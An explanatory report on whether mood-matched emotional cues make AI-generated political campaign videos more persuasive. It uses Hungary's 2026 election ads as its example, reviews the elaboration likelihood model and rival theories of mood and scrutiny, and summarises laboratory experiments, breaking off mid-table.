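# Do Mood-Matched Emotional Cues Make AI-Generated Campaign Content More Persuasive?

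## The prediction and the ideas behind it

Mood-matched persuasion means matching a message's emotion to its audience's mood to make the message more persuasive. Political campaigns have long chosen music, faces, lighting and tone of voice with this in mind. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices, music and video on request, lets them make such material quickly and in many versions. This capability and some forty years of psychological research on feeling and persuasion suggest the prediction that AI-made campaign content whose emotion fits its audience's mood will persuade more than earlier campaign content.

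From January 2026, ahead of Hungary's parliamentary election in April, a Facebook page called Not our war posted short AI-generated videos in which Hungarian soldiers die at the front or come home wounded. In one, soldiers take a frightened man away from his pregnant partner, who later stands at his grave holding the baby. Every video has sad or dramatic music. *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026), an investigation by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, reports that the page ran 132 advertisements for the videos and targeted 93 of them only at the towns of one electoral district, where the justice minister was standing for re-election. The page had no official tie to the minister or the governing party, Fidesz. But Fidesz's Budapest branch posted a similar video on 18 February, according to a Hungarian coalition's statement about children in the campaign, hosted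 by the children's-rights network Eurochild (2026). Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026) describes the video, in which a little girl weeps at a window while her father kneels blindfolded on a battlefield and is shot dead. The caption warns that Brussels is preparing to make the nightmare real and calls Fidesz "the safe choice".

Many of the viewers were probably worried already. Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, cites a survey in which 46% of Hungarians saw an immediate threat of war in 2025, a share that fell to 29% in 2026. If the prediction is right, the dark videos should have been more persuasive because they matched the public's worry. These reports can't show whether they were. The advertiser targeted viewers by town, not by mood, and believing that war is near is different from being in a worried mood when the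 video appears. Fidesz went on to lose, with 36.3% of the domestic list vote against 55.8% for the opposition party Tisza, and Political Capital concludes from surveys that the videos mostly reinforced existing loyalties. But there is no comparable election without the videos to show whether they helped or hurt the party. The same problem applies to the AI attack advertisements of the 2026 US midterms, which Solender (2026) catalogues in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Measuring the effect requires experiments, and some definitions are needed to understand them.

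### Attitudes and the two routes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out in seven postulates. An attitude is a person's general evaluation of someone or something, such as how favourably a voter regards a candidate, a party or a tax. Persuasion is any change in that evaluation that results from exposure to a communication. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes changes in behaviour, such as voting, and in beliefs about facts, such as the belief that Tisza would take Hungary into the war. Reuters cites a poll in which 23% of voters held that belief, including 57% of Fidesz voters and almost none of Tisza's. A video could shift the belief without changing how anyone rates the party, or the other way round.

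Elaboration, which this report calls "scrutiny", is how much a person thinks about the content of a message. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a message from the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax reform. One recipient goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks the family's taxes under the new rules. Another backs the plan because the Secretary seems trustworthy, or rejects it because they think any tax increase is bad. People fall along a continuum between these two, depending on their motivation (whether the issue matters to them) and ability (whether they have the knowledge, time and quiet to think about it).

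When people have both the motivation and the ability to think about a message, their attitudes change by the central route, in which they weigh the merits of the arguments and form their attitudes from their own thoughts about them. When either is low, attitudes change by the peripheral route, in which people rely on a simpler cue, such as the speaker's reputation, or just take on the feeling that comes with the message. One of the model's original examples is a person who comes to like a new political candidate because the theme music in a commercial was pleasant.

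Two of the postulates are important to the prediction. The first is that peripheral cues count for more as scrutiny falls and for less as it rises. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook-style guide, points out that rapid scrolling and information overload reduce scrutiny. This is why short emotional videos on a phone look so promising to a campaign. The second postulate is less encouraging, because it holds that attitude changes from the peripheral route should fade sooner, give way more easily to counter-arguments and predict behaviour less well than those from the central route. Petty and Cacioppo infer that a campaign relying on peripheral cues has to keep reminding its audience through repeated advertisements and posters, though they add that such reminders may be enough to win a vote. An attitude that a researcher records two minutes after a video ends may therefore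 be a poor guide to how the viewer will vote on polling day.

Emotional content can serve as an argument in the ELM, not just as a peripheral cue, because the model counts as an argument any information that the recipient sees as bearing on the merits. The same authors imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in majestic mountains. For a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough, the scenery is relevant information about the brand. An older non-smoker with no stake in the matter sees a pretty picture and likes it for a moment. The dead father in the Hungarian videos can also work in either way. His death gives a viewer who thinks conscription is the main question of the election a reason, perhaps a bad one, to vote a certain way, while someone half-watching only feels gloomy. We can't tell from the video alone which of these is happening.

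This flexibility is also the model's best-known weakness. Simply Psychology reports the criticism that a theorist can explain nearly any result afterwards by choosing which role the music or mood played. Anyone deriving a prediction from the ELM therefore needs to specify beforehand how much the audience will be thinking.

### Cues, moods and emotions

An emotional cue is a feature of a message that evokes or signals a feeling, such as a minor-key score, a crying face, a cold blue tint or the word "betrayal". According to an interview from the Illinois News Bureau, makers of political advertisements regularly change colours or lighting to make a person look ominous, and they had Photoshop long before generative AI.

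An incidental mood is a feeling that has nothing to do with the message. Petty and Briñol (2015), in their review of this research, *Emotion and persuasion*, give the example of a sad television programme around an advertisement. On a social media feed, the mood might come from the previous video or from a bad day at work. The advertiser did not cause it but may still benefit from it, because people who aren't thinking hard tend to misread where their feelings come from. In another of the review's examples, people who feel queasy in a disorienting bank lobby can form a poor opinion of the bank.

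Moods also differ from discrete emotions. A mood is a diffuse feeling, such as cheerfulness or gloom, about nothing in particular, and theorists disagree about how each mood affects thinking. Anger, fear and sadness are specific states that are all unpleasant but involve different assumptions. Anger often comes with a sense of certainty, and sadness with doubt. Petty and Briñol use "emotion" for both moods and discrete emotions, which can hide a difference that matters here. On their account, when people think little, only the valence of a feeling matters, meaning whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Angry and frightened audiences should then respond to ominous music in much the same way. A campaign that sends angry messages to angry people therefore assumes that they will think enough for the difference between anger and other unpleasant emotions to matter.

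### Three things "mood-matched" can mean

Audience matching means fitting a message's emotion to the mood its audience is already in, such as showing an anxious video to an anxious public. To do this deliberately, a campaign needs to know or guess how people feel, and it usually needs more than one version of the message.

Cross-channel matching means that the text, pictures and sound of a single message all carry the same emotion. In the Fidesz clip, for example, the mother's voice trembles, her eyes fill with tears and the caption refers to a nightmare. This kind of matching does not depend on the audience's mood, so a video can be consistent and still reach people who are in a different mood.

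The phrase can also mean simply attaching a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to a candidate, for example by playing warm strings for the campaign's own candidate and a low drone for the opponent. These cues are not matched to anything. They work by association, which works even with very simple material. Petty and Briñol describe experiments in which people came to like cartoon characters more after seeing them paired with pictures that evoke positive feelings than with pictures that evoke negative ones.

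Studies of one of these ideas are often cited as evidence for another, a mistake that the field's vocabulary makes easy. *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits* (Briñol, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes "personalised matching" as matching some aspect of a message to its recipient. The message may appeal to the recipient's values, identity or personality without involving mood. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) reports that most research on such matching has concluded that it helps, and also analyses cases in which it backfired. The review is a fair reason to take audience matching seriously, but it does not support the idea that a soundtrack which agrees with its pictures persuades better. Nor do the cartoon experiments support the idea that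 sad people are easier to persuade with sad videos.

### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the prediction is a chain of five claims:

1. An emotional cue evokes a mood, or fits one that the audience is already in.
2. Because of this, people examine the message less closely, or the feeling colours how they judge it.
3. Their attitudes then move further in the direction the campaign wants.
4. AI makes such cues better, cheaper or better aimed.
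5. The gain survives real viewing conditions, among rival messages, distractions and people who have already made up their minds.

Less scrutiny does not always make a message more persuasive. Careful thought exposes the flaws in weak arguments, but it also makes strong ones more convincing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that attentive people rate a policy at 70 out of 100 after strong arguments for it and at 40 after weak ones, while inattentive people rate it at 57 and 52. Inattention raises the rating by 12 points after weak arguments and lowers it by 13 after strong ones. A campaign with strong arguments would therefore lose support by putting its audience in a mood that discourages thinking, unless the mood itself raised ratings by more than the inattention lowered them.

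The same example shows how psychologists detect scrutiny. They write a strong and a weak version of a message, randomly assign people to read one, and measure the gap in attitudes between the two groups. A gap of 30 points suggests careful reading, and a gap of 5 suggests very little. An experiment can therefore find that a mood reduces scrutiny without finding that it makes people more favourable on average.

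The other half of the second claim, that feeling influences judgement, works differently and may require people to think. Petty and Briñol report a study by DeSteno and colleagues in which sad or angry participants read about the saddening or angering consequences of rejecting a policy. Messages that matched the reader's emotion were more persuasive, apparently because the consequences they described seemed more likely. But the effect appeared only in people with a high need for cognition, meaning a tendency to engage in careful thought. This fits poorly with the popular idea that mood matching works on viewers who aren't paying attention.

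The phrase "better, cheaper or better aimed" covers three separate advantages AI might have. An AI-made score might move people more than a composer's. It might move them just as much but cost almost nothing, so that a campaign can afford the constant reminders that peripheral persuasion seems to require. Or AI might help a campaign send each version to the people it suits, which is tailoring. Not our war had only 338 followers, but it put out 12 different videos in about seven weeks and drew nearly 800,000 views, according to Lakmusz. Output on that scale fits the claim that AI is cheaper, but it doesn't show whether any one of the videos was more persuasive than a film crew's work would have been.

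### More persuasive than what?

A claim that AI content is "more persuasive" is incomplete without a comparison. A message's persuasive advantage is the attitude change it causes minus the change that a specified comparison message causes.

To test whether one message persuades more than another, researchers randomly assign participants to see one of the two, then ask everyone the same questions, such as how favourably they rate a candidate from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in party, age and temperament, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the messages. Many studies add a group that sees no political message, so that researchers can measure how much each message changes people's answers.

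Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI-made video with ominous music lowers the rating of the candidate it attacks by 4 points. The same video without the music lowers it by 3.5 points, a human-made video by 4, and a plain text with the same arguments by 2. The size of the AI video's advantage then depends on the comparison. It is half a point over the version without music, zero over the human-made video, and 2 points over the text.

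Comparing an AI-generated video with the same video minus the emotional cue isolates the effect of the emotion, unless removing the music also makes the video so dull that people stop watching. Comparing it with a human-made version isolates what AI contributes, but the result depends heavily on who made that version, since a professional agency with a month is harder to beat than a volunteer with an hour. Comparing it with plain text tests the combined effect of pictures, voice and sound. This comparison is the easiest to misread, because an AI video that beats text may show only that video is more persuasive than text, whether it is made with AI or shot with actors.

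To separate the effect of audience matching from the general power of a sad message, an experimenter has to put some people in a sad mood and others in an angry one, then show each kind of message to some people in each group. If matched messages change attitudes more than mismatched ones, matching matters, but the result does not show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* warns that studies commonly confuse the two, and its two experiments, which tested appeals to people's motivations rather than their moods, show that mismatching can reduce persuasion. A 6-point lead for matched over mismatched messages could mean that matching gains 6 points over a neutral message, or that it gains nothing and mismatching loses 6. The experimenter can distinguish these cases only by including a neutral message. If the whole lead comes from mismatching,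 a campaign could do just as well with one neutral advertisement for everybody, and would not need AI to produce variants.

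## What the theories predict about matched emotion

In the ELM, a feeling's effect on persuasion depends on how much the person is thinking and on whether the feeling comes before or after the message. Petty and Briñol distinguish five processes by which feelings can affect persuasion. In some, matching the audience's mood makes a message more persuasive, while in others it makes no difference or makes the message less persuasive.

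### When people think little

In the simplest process, which is also the closest to the popular picture of emotional advertising, a viewer who is only half-watching judges the candidate on the screen by whether they feel good or bad. Psychologists explain this by association, by mistakes about where a feeling comes from, and by rules of thumb such as "I feel good, so I must agree". Petty and Briñol note that in all these explanations, good feelings make the viewer's attitude more favorable and bad feelings make it less so.

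If only valence counts, matching the soundtrack to the audience's mood has no effect of its own. In an invented example, a cheerful mood adds 2 points to the rating of whoever is on the screen and a gloomy mood subtracts 2, while a cheerful soundtrack adds 3 points and a gloomy one subtracts 3. A cheerful audience with a cheerful soundtrack then changes the rating by +5, and a gloomy audience with a gloomy soundtrack changes it by −5. The two mismatched combinations change it by +1 and −1, so matched and mismatched combinations both average zero.

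A campaign attacking an opponent would welcome the −5, but it could get the same result by playing sad music to an angry audience, since both feelings are unpleasant. Matching is bad advice for a campaign promoting its own candidate to gloomy people, because it means showing them a gloomy advertisement. The feeling also has to attach to the right target. The Fidesz execution video shows a weeping child and the party's own slogan, and a viewer who isn't thinking could connect the gloom with Fidesz as easily as with its opponents.

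Petty and Briñol reach a similar conclusion about fear appeals, messages that stress the terrible consequences of ignoring the speaker's advice. They expect these to do poorly with people who give them little thought, for whom fear is just an unpleasant feeling. To respond as the speaker wants, people have to work out that the threat is serious and that the recommended action would prevent it.

Matching could matter even here. Petty and Briñol suggest that someone who is thinking little may accept a message whose tone fits their mood because it "feels right" or is easier to process. The cue is then the fit itself rather than the cheerfulness or gloom. In the example above, both matched combinations would move about a point further in the direction the message argues for. But the review offers this only as a possibility, and supports it with general research on fit and ease of processing rather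 than an experiment on mood.

### When people think hard

People who are thinking carefully can treat a feeling as evidence if it seems relevant to what they are judging. Petty and Briñol cite an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which sad readers rated a sad story more highly than happy readers did, apparently because a sad story is supposed to make people sad. The unpleasant feeling therefore raised the evaluation, whereas as a simple cue it would have lowered it. This is an advantage for matching, but it applies to the story. A viewer might admire a war video for being suitably harrowing without thinking any better of the party that made it.

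A mood can also bias careful thinking without the person noticing. Some theories of memory hold that a mood makes memories and ideas of the same tone easier to bring to mind. A cheerful person can then easily imagine the jobs a new policy is said to create, and a gloomy person the jobs that rejecting it is said to cost. This makes the consequences seem more likely and the argument more convincing. This effect is the model's strongest case for audience matching, and DeSteno's result with sad and angry readers fits it well.

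However, the mood also has to fit the consequences that the message describes, so mournful music over a list of tax rates would not be enough. The arguments have to be open to interpretation, because a mood can do little for an argument that is obviously strong or weak. The mood probably works better when people aren't very aware of it. If they suspect that it is distorting their judgement, they may try to correct for it and can end up less favourable than they would have been without the bias. Heavy-handed music might therefore be less persuasive than subtle music.

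### When the feeling comes after the thinking

The ELM later gained another role for emotion, called validation. After people have thought about a message, a feeling can change how much they trust those thoughts. Happy people trust their thoughts more than sad people do, whether the thoughts are favourable or not. An uplifting final scene should therefore help an advertisement with strong arguments but hurt one with weak arguments, because it makes viewers surer of their objections. Anger and disgust can have the same effect as happiness, because people can mistake the certainty that comes with these emotions for confidence in their thoughts.

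The effect of matching also depends on timing. Petty and Briñol describe experiments by Huntsinger in which the emotion of a piece of music matched or clashed with the emotion of words flashed too quickly for participants to notice. When the match came before a message, participants examined the message less. When it came afterward, they relied more on the thoughts they already had, so argument quality affected their attitudes more. Music in a campaign video usually plays throughout, and the ELM can explain either result in that case but doesn't clearly predict which to expect.

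### Rival accounts of mood and scrutiny

Many viewers are neither too distracted to think nor determined to think hard. According to the ELM, a feeling affects how much these viewers think. Theorists disagree about whether a given feeling increases or reduces thinking, and the claim that matched cues reduce scrutiny depends on the answer.

In *Mood and persuasion*, Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) set out the mood-as-information view, in which people use their feelings as information about their situation. People in a bad mood take it as a sign that something is wrong and think carefully, while people in a good mood take it as a sign that all is well and rely on shortcuts. Strong arguments should therefore be more persuasive to people in a bad mood, and weak arguments to people in a good mood. On this view, the audience's mood affects persuasion, but the emotion of the message doesn't have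 to match it.

Schwarz and colleagues also discuss a more direct effect, in which people answer a hard question by asking themselves how they feel about it. In a telephone survey they cite, people reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realised where their mood came from. If a campaign relies on its audience's existing mood, anything that reminds viewers of the real source of that mood should likewise weaken the effect.

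The hedonic contingency view is based on the idea that happy people want to stay happy. Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*, argue that people in a good mood pay more attention than others to how a task will make them feel. The view therefore predicts that they will examine an uplifting message closely and avoid thinking about a depressing one. Showing a cheerful advertisement to a cheerful audience would then increase scrutiny, whereas the popular version of the matching idea assumes that it reduces scrutiny.

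Ziegler (2010), in *Mood, source characteristics, and message processing*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Ziegler argues that happy people expect good things, gloomy people expect bad ones, and both think harder when something contradicts their expectations. A message that fits the mood should therefore receive less scrutiny, whether the mood is good or bad. Of the theories here, this comes closest to a general reason to think that matching makes people less critical. But Ziegler's experiments varied what participants learned about the speaker's honesty and likability, and a gloomy soundtrack may not confirm an expectation the way a dishonest speaker does. Petty and Briñol report that Ziegler and colleagues later tried to reconcile the two views and found that each held under different conditions. Happy people thought less about an unwelcome message if it threatened their mood, and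 more if it didn't.

Other theories concern certainty. Tiedens and Linton, whose work Petty and Briñol review, propose that people think less when an emotion makes them feel sure of things and more when it makes them feel doubtful. Happiness and anger are associated with certainty, while sadness and worry are associated with doubt. The theory therefore predicts that angry audiences will think less than anxious ones, which matters for campaigns that use both emotions. However, one study found more scrutiny among angry people and another found less. Petty and Briñol suggest that the effect depends on whether people focus on the certainty that comes with anger or on its unpleasantness.

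An older explanation is that a good mood fills the mind with pleasant thoughts, leaving less capacity to think about the message. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of research on feelings and thinking, describes such capacity explanations as out of fashion, because both pleasant and unpleasant feelings can increase or reduce thinking, depending on the context.

Albarracín and Kumkale (2003), in *Affect as Information in Persuasion*, examine when people use a feeling as a basis for their attitude, whereas the theories so far are about how much people think. They propose that a person first has to notice the feeling and then decide whether it is relevant. People who are both distracted and uninterested don't notice it, so it has no influence. People who are attentive and interested notice it, realise that it has nothing to do with the issue, and set it aside. Only those in between notice the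 feeling but fail to dismiss it, so an incidental mood should have the most influence at a moderate level of thought.

The two-stage model and the ELM disagree about the people who seem most promising to a campaign, those scrolling through a feed with little interest in politics. The ELM predicts that a simple emotional cue will influence these people the most, while the two-stage model predicts that an incidental mood will have almost no influence on them. The first of Albarracín and Kumkale's experiments supported the two-stage model's prediction, and a good mood even made attitudes less favorable among the most attentive participants. The disagreement is limited, though, because the two-stage model covers only the use of feelings as information. Albarracín and Kumkale accept that feelings may also work more automatically, for example by triggering a reflex to approach or avoid something.

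The table below applies the theories to four audiences. Mood-as-information, hedonic contingency and Ziegler's theory of mood-congruent expectancies cover pleasant and unpleasant moods in general, so their entries for anxious and angry audiences are their predictions for unpleasant moods.

| Theory | Happy audience | Sad audience | Anxious audience | Angry audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-as-information | Less scrutiny | More scrutiny | More scrutiny | More scrutiny |
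| Hedonic contingency | More scrutiny of uplifting messages, less of depressing ones | Tone of the message matters less | As for sad | As for sad |
| Mood-congruent expectancies | Less scrutiny of expected good news, more of unexpected bad news | Less scrutiny of expected bad news, more of unexpected good news | As for sad | As for sad |
| Certainty appraisals | Less scrutiny | More scrutiny | More scrutiny | Less scrutiny, if people focus on the certainty |
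| Two-stage model | At moderate thought, the mood raises ratings | At moderate thought, the mood lowers ratings | As for sad | As for sad |

Ziegler predicts that an anxious audience will scrutinize a frightening campaign video less, whereas Schwarz predicts more scrutiny, as do Tiedens and Linton. For a happy audience watching an uplifting video, Ziegler's prediction conflicts with that of the hedonic contingency view.

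### Why less scrutiny may not help

Even if matching does reduce scrutiny, that helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones, as the earlier example of attentive and inattentive people showed. A simple formula adds the emotional cue to that example:

attitude change = e·q + (1 − e)·c

Here e is elaboration, from 0 for someone who ignores the arguments to 1 for someone who judges entirely by them. The pull of the arguments is q, and the pull of the emotional cue is c. Both are in points on a 0-to-100 rating and are positive when they move people the way the campaign wants. The formula is a teaching device. Petty and Cacioppo describe the ELM's trade-off between arguments and cues only in words.

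Suppose a cue has a pull of 4 points, a strong message's arguments have a pull of 10, and a weak message's arguments have a pull of −1 because people who think about them come up with objections. For attentive viewers, with elaboration (e) at 0.8, the strong message gains 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points, and the weak message gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0 points. If e falls to 0.3, the strong message gains only 5.8 points, while the weak one gains 2.5. Lowering e by an amount d changes the result by d × (c − q), so it helps the campaign only if the cue's pull, c, is greater than the arguments' pull, q.

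Matching might also strengthen the cue itself. But for the strong message to return to 8.8 points with inattentive viewers, c would have to more than double, from 4 to about 8.3.

The formula also assumes that the cue gains whatever influence the arguments lose. This is roughly the ELM's position, but other theorists disagree. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) compares the ELM with Chaiken and Eagly's closely related heuristic-systematic model. In that model, people can rely on cues and think about arguments at the same time, so more of one need not mean less of the other.

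Research on mood also gives some reason to doubt the assumption. *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics* points out that many studies have found that people in a good mood make less effort, but that evidence that they rely more on cues is lacking. *Affect and persuasion* reports that a good mood made people less motivated to process both the content of a message and the cues around it. If the weight on the cue stays at 0.2 when elaboration falls to 0.3, the weak message gains 0.5 points instead of 2.5. People in a good mood may take in less of everything, in which case the campaign's video would hardly affect them.

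### How long the change should last

The ELM's claim that low-thought attitude change is weaker rests on an account of memory. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, someone who thinks through arguments has to recall what they already know about the issue each time they consider a new argument. This strengthens the links between the pieces of that knowledge and makes the resulting attitude easier to recall, defend and act on. Someone who relies on a cue may recall the issue only once, to attach a feeling to it. People may also be more confident in a conclusion because they know they thought hard about it.

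The effect of a matched message should last fairly well if the message persuades careful readers by making the consequences it describes seem more likely, but it should fade if the message works because it feels right to someone who is scrolling. Suppose, continuing the example, that after a month the cue's contribution has halved and the arguments' contribution is unchanged. The strong message then keeps 8.4 of its 8.8 points among attentive viewers, while the weak message keeps only 1.1 of its 2.5 among inattentive viewers.

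Repetition could make up for some of this. Petty and Briñol accept that repeatedly pairing a candidate with a feeling may produce a stable attitude that comes to mind quickly, and that such an attitude can guide decisions made without much thought. But these claims about how long attitudes last are mostly deductions from the general theory. They note in the same review that there is very little research on the strength of attitudes formed through different emotional processes, so the fading of matched emotional appeals is not an established fact.

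### Can the ELM be wrong?

Matched emotion is a good test of the complaint that the ELM is too flexible. If a gloomy viewer is persuaded more by a gloomy campaign advertisement than by a cheerful one, the fit may have felt right, or the mood may have made the warnings seem likely. If the gloomy advertisement is less persuasive, the viewer may have associated the unpleasant feeling with the candidate, or noticed the mood and overcorrected. If there is no difference, two of these effects may have cancelled out. A theory that fits all three results doesn't predict which one will occur. *The elaboration likelihood model: review, critique and research agenda* also lists the model's assumptions and its descriptive nature among the main issues with it.

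A defender of the model can reply that each role applies only under certain conditions. If researchers control how much people are thinking and when the feeling occurs, the ELM makes predictions that could fail, including predictions about differences in how people reach the same attitude. Petty and Briñol cite an experiment in which a humorous television programme made viewers like an advertised pen more, whether or not they had a reason to think about the advertisement. The humour worked by producing more favourable thoughts about the pen only among viewers who had such a reason. A different pattern in those thoughts would have counted against the model. This is a good answer for the laboratory, where researchers can set the level of thinking in advance and measure it afterwards, but it helps less with a real campaign, where nobody knows how hard each viewer was thinking.

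Conflicting findings gave Petty and Cacioppo another reason to propose several processes. By the 1970s, researchers had found that nearly every factor they studied increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in still others. Even a speaker's expertise sometimes reduced persuasion. *Persuasion: From Single to Multiple to Metacognitive Processes*, a later overview of the field, attributes much of the confusion to the assumption that a factor such as emotion could work in only one way.

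Kruglanski and Thompson deny that persuasion needs two routes. In their unimodel, arguments and cues are both evidence, and people reason from either in the same way. In their example, Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon, a refrigerant, should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener accepts this because he believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned. Another accepts it because she believes that experts are usually right. The ELM would put these listeners on different routes, but Kruglanski and Thompson argue that both have applied a general belief to a particular fact. In their view, persuasion depends on how relevant the evidence seems, how complicated it is, and whether the person has the motivation and capacity to deal with it, regardless of whether the evidence is an argument or a cue.

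Under the unimodel, how easily viewers can take in a campaign video's content matters more than the type of content. Ominous music would persuade a distracted viewer who believes that whatever makes them uneasy is dangerous. A plain caption saying that a candidate voted to cut pensions could persuade the same viewer just as well, because it is short and obviously relevant. An emotional cue that took effort to understand would fail with that viewer, just as a long argument would. If this is right, experiments that compare a brief emotional cue with pages of argument can't show that emotion is especially persuasive to inattentive people, because those people may only be responding to brevity.

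The proposal drew fifteen commentaries, including one by Petty and colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered their critics in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. A later comparison of the models, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, favors the ELM. It concludes that the unimodel doesn't fix the ELM's supposed faults or explain anything the ELM can't, and that distinguishing between processes helps researchers understand when and how attitudes change.

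The broader evidence for the ELM is mixed. Simply Psychology cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Carpenter, which broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But Schultz, Kitchen and colleagues repeated an ELM experiment, which they call the most-cited study in advertising research, to check whether a theory from the age of mass media still applies in an interactive marketplace. They reproduced just three of its 27 findings. Both results could be right, since a general pattern can hold across many experiments even if one famous experiment fails to replicate in a new setting. However, an AI-made video in a social media feed is much closer to the interactive setting than to the mass-media one.

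## Laboratory experiments on mood and scrutiny

Psychologists have tested these rival accounts mostly by putting some people in a good mood and others in a bad or neutral one, then comparing how much more strong arguments persuade each group than weak ones do.

Researchers used this design before applying it to moods. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement that gave strong or weak arguments for a product and featured either sports celebrities or average citizens. Argument quality mattered more to students with high involvement in the product, and the endorser mattered more to those with low involvement. The experiment provides little evidence about moods, and Schultz, Kitchen and colleagues had little success when they later repeated it.

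### How to read the results

In this invented example, four groups of students read a message in favour of a new local tax and then rate the tax from 0 to 100.

| Mood | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 68 | 44 | 24 | 56 |
| Happy | 61 | 57 | 4 | 59 |

The 24-point gap among the sad students suggests that they noticed whether the arguments were any good, and the 4-point gap among the happy students suggests that they mostly didn't. The happy students' average was 3 points higher, but only because the experimenter gave half of the students weak arguments. Cheering readers up would lose a campaign 7 points with the strong message and gain it 13 with the weak one.

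Now suppose the happy students had given ratings of 74 and 50. Their gap would also be 24, so the mood would have added 6 points to each rating without changing scrutiny. Schwarz and colleagues use this contrast to tell the theories apart. If a mood works as a simple cue, it should raise or lower ratings whatever the arguments are, but if it changes how much people think, its effect should depend on argument quality.

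Schwarz and colleagues point out that a bad mood might make people apply harsher standards rather than think harder. Sad students would then accept strong arguments and reject weak ones, while happy students, with lower standards, would accept both. The table would look the same even if everyone had thought equally hard. To rule this out, researchers also ask participants to list their thoughts, or they disrupt participants' thinking and check whether the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments closes.

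### Sad students and higher fees

Much of the case that good moods reduce scrutiny rests on a 1990 paper by Herbert Bless, Schwarz and colleagues, which reports two experiments with 162 women students. According to Handley and Lassiter's *Mood and Information Processing* (2002), the students learned that their fees would go up the following year and then received 11 strong or 11 weak arguments for the increase. Only the strong arguments persuaded sad students. Happy students found both sets equally persuasive, unless the experimenters had told them to pay attention to the content.

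In the second experiment, some students worked on a distracting task while they took in the message. Among sad students, the distraction removed the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. It made no difference to happy students, who apparently hadn't been examining the arguments even without it.

These extra conditions make the harsher-standards explanation unlikely. Happy students could tell good arguments from bad when asked to, and sad students could do so only when they had enough free attention. The results also suggest that a good mood makes people less willing to think, not less able. One instruction reversed the effect, so a cheerful voter who cares about an issue may well recognize a weak argument.

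*Affect and persuasion* extended the finding from opinions to behaviour. In a field setting, the content of a message affected people's actions less when they were in a good mood than when they were in a neutral one. Handley and Lassiter describe an experiment by the same researchers in which a woman asked people to donate to an organisation for disabled students and gave either one strong reason or one weak one. A request with a single reason is more like a campaign video than a message with 11 arguments about fees is.

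These experiments could suggest that a campaign with a weak case should reach people when they are cheerful. They give such a campaign no reason to show grim videos to a gloomy public, because the sad participants scrutinized the arguments more carefully.

### Good news and bad news

But a fee increase is bad news for students, so happy participants may have avoided thinking about it to protect their mood, as the hedonic contingency view predicts. They might respond differently to a pleasant message. Wegener, Petty and Smith tested this in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*. In their first experiment, the message did not threaten participants' mood, and a happy mood could lead people to examine it more closely than a neutral mood did.

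Their second experiment used a plan that linked tuition fees to part-time work for the university. The introduction presented the plan either as a welcome chance to pay less in return for optional work, or as a burden, since students who refused to work would have to pay the higher out-of-state rate. The arguments were the same in both versions. Happy students examined the arguments more closely after the uplifting introduction than after the depressing one, while sad students examined them closely after both.

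Schwarz and Clore objected that a cover page had given participants a hint by telling them that the article would make them feel happy, or sad, if they thought about it carefully. Handley and Lassiter repeated the experiment with 346 undergraduates and gave half of them a neutral title and no cover page. The objection was wrong about happy students, who examined the uplifting version more closely than the depressing one with or without the hint. The hint did matter for sad students, who also examined the uplifting version more closely when there was no hint.

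Handley and Lassiter suspect that many earlier experiments gave such hints by accident. Before Bless's students heard any arguments, for example, they learned that their fees would rise. If this is right, sad people have seemed to be careful readers partly because they knew that something unpleasant was coming. A video that starts playing in a feed gives less warning, although a familiar party logo might provide some.

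The results for the unwarned students are the most relevant to mood matching, and they don't support it. Happy and sad students alike scrutinized the uplifting message more than the depressing one, so a matching message received more scrutiny from happy students and less from sad ones. On this evidence, a campaign that wants to avoid scrutiny would show everyone the same depressing message.

Handley and Lassiter also had participants watch videos and mark each point where they saw a meaningful action. People who mark more actions generally take in more of what they see. Happy and sad participants marked fewer actions in a neutral video than in a positive one, while people in a neutral mood marked about as many in both. Video is closer to campaign advertising than an essay on tuition is, but these videos contained no argument, and the researchers caution that the results may hold only for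 men.

### Speakers who don't fit the mood

Ziegler's theory of mood-congruent expectancies is more favorable to matching. In his 2010 experiments, happy people distinguished strong arguments from weak ones only if they had first learned that the speaker was dishonest or dislikable, while sad people did so only if the speaker was honest or likable. Participants also reported more surprise when a speaker's likability clashed with their mood, which fits the idea that people think more carefully when their expectations are violated.

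In *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, Ziegler and Diehl (2011) varied two traits of a speaker. They recruited 137 students in a university cafeteria in Tübingen, Germany, and had them spend eight minutes writing about a happy or sad event from their lives. The students then read about Maarten van E., a city planner who supported a new tunnel under Antwerp harbour. In one version, he had reported an overpayment of his bonus before anyone noticed it, and in another, he had refused to return the money. The students also read that either 67% or 34% of the local population agreed with him. The strong arguments for the tunnel included a 70% cut in traffic noise for residents, and the weak ones included a 2% cut in exhaust fumes.

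An honest speaker with majority support matches a happy student's mood on both traits, and a dishonest speaker with minority support matches a sad student's mood on both. The table gives the average opinion of the tunnel on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Speaker's traits | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | Gap |
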